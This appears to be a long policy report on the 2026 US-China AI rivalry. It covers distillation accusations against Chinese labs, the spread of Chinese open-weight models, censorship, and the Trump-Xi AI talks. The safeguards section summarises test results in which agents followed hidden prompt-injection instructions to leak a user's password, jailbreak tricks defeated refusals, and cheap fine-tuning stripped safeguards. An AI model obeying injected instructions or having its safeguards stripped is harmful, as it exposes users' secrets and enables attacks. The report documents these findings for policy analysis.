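In a White House memorandum on 23 April (NSTM-4), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. But he also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). On 22 July, six days after Kimi K3 came out, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

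The broadest accusation came in September, in a joint advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "core" of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

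### The Chinese replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and a spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's progress in AI. DeepSeek had answered more carefully in 2025, when the published version of its R1 paper said that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that the company had not added them deliberately.

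Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, mocked the charge over K3. He wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out Moonshot adding some late in training. Fable had been public for a few days in June, before the Commerce Department's order, and the last stages of training can be short. DeepSeek used less than 0.2 percent of V3's chip time for post-training.

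The fullest Chinese reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It defends distillation as established industry practice and accuses the United States of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the early open models Alpaca and Vicuna on material from OpenAI's GPT models without being accused of theft. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor admitted it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic itself had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

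The Cursor example is the weakest of these comparisons because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer, although they were small research projects and not commercial rivals. The authors' lawsuit is the most embarrassing comparison for Anthropic, which now objects to others training on its work without permission. Courts have yet to decide whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes its intellectual property, so calling it "theft" is disputed. But none of these comparisons rebuts the accusation of fraud, because opening thousands of accounts under false names would be wrong however the outputs were used.

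### What the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that people working for Chinese developers collected a very large number of answers from Claude. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and the company used its February statement to argue for chip controls. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, and three government agencies later gave details for each company, though they may have relied partly on data from the American companies.

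The totals are less useful as a measure of training data. Some of Moonshot's traffic came from ordinary customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of it. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

The link between those answers and a finished model is usually inferred. K3 often calls itself Claude and writes rather like Fable, and Chris McGuire cited both in his CFR interview as further signs of distillation. These signs are weak, because the internet is full of Claude's writing and any model trained on enough of it may copy the name. Anthropic's accusation also suggests that Moonshot was sending some customers' requests to Claude, and if so, Claude itself could have answered when people asked "Kimi" its name. Testing the downloaded weights would remove that doubt. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft'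 by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, found researchers who saw no evidence for the charge, and some who pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Kratsios's claim about Fable remains an allegation. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had traced to Chinese developers targeted its Opus models. It mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only developer it described as targeting Fable was Z.ai. The Chinese government's role is also unproven. The three agencies wrote that the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered them.

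### How much of the gap distillation explains

The exchanges contain enough text to matter for training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. According to CNAS, that is far more than the about 6.4 billion tokens of worked answers DeepSeek used to train R1. It is only 1 to 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pretraining data, but carefully chosen answers teach a model much more per token than ordinary web pages. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of similar length, they would contain roughly 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

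CNAS argues that so many well-run companies would be unlikely to put this much effort into distillation if it didn't work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many months the companies gained. Measuring that properly would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the Chinese companies has the model or the data to do it.

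Chinese models' lag behind American ones peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and was much shorter by the time R1 came out. The three agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024 at the latest. But between those dates Chinese developers were also learning to use reinforcement learning and sharing their methods, so distillation can't explain all of the narrowing, and the timing doesn't show how much it contributed.

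K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that heavy distillation from Claude could explain the gap. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good attacks to learn from. The government testers had turned those safeguards off, so they measured skills that Moonshot could not easily have copied.

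A simpler explanation also fits. Moonshot may have spent its limited computing power on skills that customers pay for, which rarely include attacking Chrome. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese models generally, that copying and setting priorities can produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. K3 was also weak at very hard mathematics, which no safeguard blocks. If Anthropic is right that distilled reasoning carries over into hacking, a heavily distilled K3 should perhaps have been better at hacking.

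In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their report has a classified annex, which may contain better evidence. The public evidence supports the weaker conclusion that distillation has very probably shortened China's lag, by an amount nobody can yet measure.

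### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher can't outperform it, except by luck, because the training loss is lowest when its outputs match the teacher's. Its developer also has to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers, train on them and test the result. By then the American company may have a better model.

But developers don't have to copy everything. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 40 percent of its attempts. With five independent attempts at each problem, the chance of at least one correct answer is

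1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 percent.

If a computer can check the answers, the developer can train the student model only on the correct ones. The student may then get more than 40 percent right on its first attempt. It can also learn from several teachers, such as one for programming and another for mathematics, and then improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The first version of AlphaGo learned to imitate human Go players before it played against itself and became better than any of them.

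Z.ai may be a recent example of a company catching up with one American model by distilling another. Anthropic says that it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which only selected partners can use. But the House committees say that by September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, an American developer had found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well. Z.ai had collected answers to hacking problems from another American company's best model, so it could learn from a strong model without needing access to Mythos Preview.

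A Chinese developer that uses distillation could therefore still take the lead. To do so, it would have to discover things it couldn't learn from any American model, and the experiments for that require many chips.

### What the countermeasures achieved

American companies acted first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic blocked suspicious requests, asked some customers to prove their identity, and had Claude show a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text.

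The government mostly offered help and threatened penalties. In NSTM-4 it promised to share information with companies, coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that these measures would frighten Chinese laboratories. In November the two House committees were still urging the government to impose costs on illicit extraction.

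Anthropic's figures suggest that the doubts were justified, at least until the summer. Its count for Moonshot rose almost sevenfold between the two reports, and its count for DeepSeek about eightyfold, although better detection may account for part of the increase. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba switched to another. In the clearest but narrow success, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards got in the way. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff thought were less well protected.

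In September the three agencies suggested that developers could also quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This might spoil the stolen data, but The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely, which is one reason he wants tighter limits on computing power. By December the lag was still about six months, though many of the defences were too new to have affected the models then on sale.

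### Copying a rocket and copying a model

During the space race, a country that stole information about a rival's spacecraft still had to build its own. Around 1960, CIA officers secretly borrowed a Soviet lunar spacecraft from a travelling exhibition overnight and photographed its insides. They learned something about the factories that made it, but this knowledge brought the United States no closer to the Moon. The Soviet Union later built a space shuttle, Buran, that closely resembled the American one. It flew only once, in 1988, more than seven years after the American shuttle's first flight.

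A model's answers are much more useful to a rival than photographs of a rocket were in the space race, because the rival can train its own model directly on them. The rival still has to pretrain a good model first, which only a few companies can afford, but it can then gain in weeks some of the skills that took the leader months to develop.

Copying a model this way can also reveal customers' secrets to the model's developer. Anthropic found surveillance data on one person in the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. The user, who believed they were using Kimi, had asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic thinks the user was probably connected to the Chinese military.

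## Chinese open-weight models abroad and who sets norms for AI use

If Anthropic is right about the Chengdu surveillance data, Moonshot could pass it to Claude because the user was connected to Moonshot's own service. A company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own computers sends Moonshot nothing, and many companies outside China now use Chinese models this way. American politicians also worry that the country supplying the world's AI will set the norms on what people may use AI for, what models may say and what safeguards they carry.

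### How far Chinese models have spread

The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models that handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and together they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53 percent of the total, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). American companies on the platform sent about 58 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in July, up from less than 10 percent in early 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

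These shares don't describe the whole market, because OpenRouter's data excludes purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The totals also mostly reflect long, repetitive jobs, for which a low price is especially attractive. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens by November, up from 19 percent in December 2025, and an agent may reread its own work hundreds of times during one task.

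A share of tokens is also much larger than a share of money. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compared two models with equal scores on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, about four times as much. If Chinese models process a share s of all tokens and American models cost r times as much, the Chinese share of spending is

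s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

With s at 0.53 and r at 4, that comes to about 22 percent. The real price ratio varies from model to model, but Chinese models can process most of the tokens while bringing in a small part of the revenue. Some of that revenue goes to other companies instead of the developers, because anyone may sell access to an open-weight model.

House investigators found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on the leading site for sharing open models. Programmers had also published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, Luong reports. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, because many people download a model and try it only once, while a large company can serve millions of customers from a single copy.

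Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, but that American patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the models and prefer not to say so. Publication delay may explain part of the difference, since the patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, and few American companies were using Chinese models before 2025.

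The evidence for other countries is weaker. Microsoft, which competes with Chinese developers, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. American companies restrict or refuse service in some of these places, so DeepSeek did not always have to outcompete them.

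*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists low training costs, national prestige and a wish to undercut American companies' revenue among the reasons Chinese companies give their models away. Tech Policy Press adds that a developer short of chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users on their own chips.

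### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 two House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, published a joint report about American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the Select Committee's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined where the models came from, how developers had trained them, and whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Their staff received documents and briefings from three companies.

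According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, used a Moonshot model in Composer 2, but this became public only after an outside programmer recognised the model.

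The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were already common in the American economy but hard to track, and that companies chose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. American developers had little to offer in the same category. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

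They also accused Beijing of using open weights to make other countries dependent. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". China's State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with international influence, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms with the developer. The researchers' phrase is good evidence of what some people close to the Chinese government hope for, but much weaker evidence of why Moonshot or DeepSeek published a particular model, since both had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

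The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen also recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure.

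Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the report. He told Smalley that companies would always ignore security in pursuit of lower costs (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Months earlier, Chinese experts had called the investigation political in the state-run Global Times and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

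A better objection, based on the committees' own evidence, is that most companies could replace a Chinese model much more easily than carriers could replace Huawei's equipment, which meant sending crews to thousands of radio masts. DoorDash needed up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. It counted a model family as deployed once computing and running costs reached $5,000, so all 25 families together might have cost as little as $125,000. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

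The comparison with Huawei fits hidden models better. A company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has, and Cursor's customers didn't know they were using one from Moonshot. This is a strong argument for the bill of materials, which would inform buyers without forbidding anything.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The American government has restricted its own use of Chinese models much more than use by companies. In July 2026, Engadget reported that officials wanted to limit corporate use as well (Cooper, 2026). Congress was also working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026).

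In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all civilian federal agencies' systems. Moolenaar welcomed the ban in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) and asked Congress to pass his No Adversarial AI Act, which would extend the ban to every model from countries the United States considers adversaries. The October ban covers only DeepSeek, which by then no longer made the best Chinese model.

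In a July 2026 letter, technology companies argued against early restrictions on open-weight models. Jin and colleagues report that Nvidia and other companies made a related argument, that American leadership depends on widely used open models as well as the best closed ones. Nvidia has an interest in open models because people who run them need chips. But the argument doesn't depend on that interest, because without Chinese models most American universities and small companies would have to use weaker open models or pay for closed ones.

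A ban would also be hard to enforce because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Officials could stop large cloud companies from offering Chinese models and police federal contractors, but they could hardly stop a programmer who already had a copy from using it.

Several proposals would instead give companies a better American option. The Energy Department has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Both measures would take longer than a ban, but they address the reason companies chose Chinese models.

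### What a model will and will not say

Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. Soon after the release of DeepSeek's R1, Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI models, gave it 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square killings. R1 refused 85 percent of them or answered with the government's position. Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure is not representative of political questions in general. When the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, a DeepSeek model refused more than a third, while American models refused less than 3 percent.

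Refusals are easier to notice than misleading answers. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims as fact four times as often as American models did. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. That pattern fits a company obeying its government better than one trying to persuade foreigners. CNAS (2026) reviewed seven Chinese developers and reported that their models were becoming more aligned with the Communist Party with each release.

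Political training can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software and found serious flaws in 19 percent of its answers. When the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet, the share rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended result of training R1 to react badly to certain words, which made it worse at any task that mentioned them. A customer who tested the model only on ordinary programming problems would miss this, and the House committees cited research of this kind as a reason for closer testing.

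The American government also has views on what models should say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and he named diversity policies as an example of what to keep out. The order is far weaker than the Chinese rules because it applies only to government purchases, not to everything a company offers the public. But a foreign government choosing between American and Chinese models could reasonably notice that politicians in both countries want to influence the answers.

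### Safeguards

A developer also decides which requests its model should refuse because they are dangerous. Chinese models have often been worse at refusing them. CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that testers had hidden in material the agents were reading, such as an email telling the agent to send out the user's password. The figure comes from CAISI's 2025 tests of models that DeepSeek has since replaced. In the same tests, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly harmful requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

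Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking requests from UK AISI and CAISI testers either. But Moonshot decided to make K3.1 Pro worse at writing exploits, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer has become more careful as its models have become more capable.

Further training can remove even good safeguards from an open-weight model. Z.ai's newest open model at the time of the House investigation refused about 95 percent of harmful requests. After testers spent an estimated $4,400 on further training, it refused only 3 to 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness.

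The chairmen give a recent example of the danger. In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case doesn't prove that the model was essential, since hackers broke into banks before DeepSeek existed.

How well safeguards prevent misuse depends less on the most capable model than on the least restricted model that is good enough for the job. Even if Anthropic blocked every hacking request, a criminal could still download another model. An American lead therefore does little to spread American safeguards unless open-weight models are too weak to do serious harm. The hacking ability of Z.ai's newest open model makes that assumption much harder to rely on.

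Developers of open-weight models also give up most of their control over military use. The House committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and another project that called for models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet. The military can use these models without telling the developers. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because the Pentagon needed its agreement.

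### Who can cut off access

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed foreign customers that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a model overnight. Companies abroad that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks. TechDefused reported that Z.ai offered its own models as an alternative. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), experts thought such improvised decisions were undermining the government's effort to sell American AI abroad.

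In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks included unreleased models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). The commerce ministry reportedly led the talks. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted something like Washington's control over Mythos.

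Xi Jinping seemed to want both openness and control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's release, he urged his audience to encourage open source, then called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a three-level compromise. Developers would publish basic models freely, officials would review frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, also doubts that China's most powerful models will remain free to download. Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro's weights since the July meetings, so any such limits have not yet stopped the release of the best Chinese models.

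Airbnb could keep using its copies of Qwen whatever Beijing decided, but without updates they would soon fall behind the frontier. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on the ECI, a copy 5 points behind in July 2026 would be 19 points behind a year later. Foreign users of an open-weight model depend on its developer for improvements, but not for daily access as users of a closed model do.

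### What each country offers the world

On 23 July 2025, the day Trump presented *Winning the Race*, he also signed an order to promote exports of American AI. He wanted other countries to adopt "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models". Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data centres and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care and farming, and would name their target countries. The government would support the winning proposals with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

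Three days later in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan called AI an "international public good" and set out 13 points, including shared open-source technology, help for developing countries with data centres and training, and common technical standards. It proposed making the United Nations the main forum for setting rules. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

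American companies would sell a working system that came with American technical standards. The American order has money behind it but gives buyers no say in the rules. Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China was offering membership of an organisation, a voice in making the rules, and models that anyone could already download. The Chinese text appeals to governments that resent rules made in Washington, but it contains no budget.

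China's government has offered other countries equal participation in AI, while Chinese companies sell packages of their own. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would run DeepSeek's models on 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips. She called it the first such system outside China, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. The US government had warned other countries about using Huawei's chips the week before, and Malaysia also wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

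By late 2026, it was unclear how either offer would proceed. The Commerce Department opened the American programme in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work. Thirteen months later, the department's new licence rules for advanced chips covered some of the most likely customers for an American package, including Indonesia and Malaysia. Both policies are defensible, but a buyer in Jakarta will find it hard to tell whether the US government wants the sale. China was promoting shared open-source technology to the world while its officials discussed keeping the best models at home.

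### Whether the leader sets the norms

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, believes that AI's moral character is at stake in the competition. He fears that the systems people use for health, money and education could carry the values of a government that spies on its citizens and suppresses dissent. But in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he rejects the idea that American values will spread automatically if American models stay ahead.

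Drexel's main example is the internet. American engineers designed it to be open and hard to control, yet China built a heavily censored version with help from American companies and has since exported the tools. He thinks AI could go the same way. Chinese "smart city" systems, which link cameras and other sensors to software for police and city officials, are already spreading in developing countries. He also criticises American developers, whose products have made political deception easier, and wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should look like.

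The smart cities are his best evidence, because police who buy a surveillance system usually intend to use it to watch people. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, since most of these systems rely on cameras, databases and face recognition, and many predate DeepSeek. A government could also buy American cloud computing and use it for surveillance.

The space race gives some support to the idea that the leader sets norms, though the leader may not benefit most from them. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik flew over dozens of countries without permission, and no government made a serious protest. This helped establish that satellites may pass over anyone's territory. The norm benefited the United States more than the Soviet Union, because the United States was planning spy satellites and had worried that Moscow would object to them.

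Other countries can modify open-weight models, which they had little chance to do with the spacecraft of the space race. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China, using some 40,000 example prompts. Later that year AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that had previously used models from Meta and Google, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. The programme trained Qwen on more than 100 billion additional tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 36 trillion that Alibaba had used. This relatively small amount of training let Singapore choose much of the model's regional knowledge and conversational style.

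Retraining has limits. Perplexity knew which subjects to test because Chinese censorship is well known, but nobody would have thought to check whether the word "Tibet" made the model write less secure code. Most users won't retrain the model at all. An Ethiopian start-up with three programmers, for example, will probably use it as released.

Countries that use foreign models also apply their own laws to them. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because the company would not properly explain what it did with users' data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models, including American and Chinese companies, to test them for serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have fallen below that threshold, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model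 was well above it. Although Europe has never built the world's best model, it has used its market to set rules for technology companies before.

European governments would still rather not depend on either country, because they worry about censorship in Chinese services, how those services handle data, and sudden decisions by the US government. In November 2025 France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on Europe's digital independence and announced a plan for the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI to public offices. Mistral's models were less capable than the best American and Chinese ones, but routine work such as sorting a tax office's letters does not require the best model.

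Other countries therefore get much more practical benefits from this contest than they got from the race to the Moon. In 1969 they could admire Apollo, and a few could ask for a launch into orbit. Now a government can download a strong Chinese model, buy an American service for harder work and apply its own laws to both. A country with money and engineers can set many of its own norms this way. Poorer countries have less choice, because they will often use whatever is cheapest and leave the supplier's norms in place.

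## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 on AI

A government can apply its own laws to the AI models its citizens use, but only the US and Chinese governments have much influence over how companies build the most capable ones. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Both governments say they will talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents, but only the American side says they have agreed on anything more specific.

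### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Until the spring, Trump's officials had shown little interest in talking to China about AI. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the debut of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments and led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit, about an emergency channel. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), published in China Daily, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments.

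Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said afterwards that they had focused on trade and AI (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). The Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security.

Trump's public comments gave little sign of an agreement. Hours before the Washington summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi opened the summit by saying AI should always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

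The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September. The two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would hold its next exchange by November, and would open a communication channel for AI incidents (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Both governments announced the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which China has been promoting through the United Nations.

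After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

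### Where the two accounts differ

The Trump administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, a term researchers reserve for AI far beyond human ability. The SI Dialogue could therefore cover any chatbot already on sale, although its name suggests a discussion of future systems.

The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence". But in Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting, only Trump uses it, while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording matters little by itself, but it suggests some caution about American statements of what both sides have agreed.

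That caution matters more for the military agreement. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version might cover a drone choosing its own route, while the second might cover only something like a missile strike. China's official English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention military decisions or guardrails.

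Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described, since official accounts of summits leave out a great deal. But the two governments have not published an agreed text. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that commitment. It was only one sentence long but took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent describes it, would cover many more weapons and decisions.

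It is also unclear whether the new dialogue has properly started. Bessent said on 10 November that the United States had begun it (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). In a Xinhua report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote that the two countries were still establishing it. The White House referred to a "next" exchange, which suggests that it counted the New York talks as the first. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December.

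Bessent and He led the New York talks, but it is not clear whether they will lead the dialogue permanently. Both work mainly on economic policy, whereas the American delegation to the two governments' first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Bessent and He have better access to their presidents than most diplomats do, but they would need specialists to discuss how to test a model for hacking skills. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

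The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The attacks on South Korean banks that autumn illustrate the difficulty. A hacker reportedly used a Chinese open-weight model, but the victims were in a third country and there was no sign that either government was involved. A narrow definition would exclude such a case, while a very broad one could overwhelm officials with reports of ordinary cybercrime.

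### Hopes and doubts about the talks

ThePrint reported that Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, expected limited results from the September talks but thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the outlet that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. He said Chinese officials worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough.

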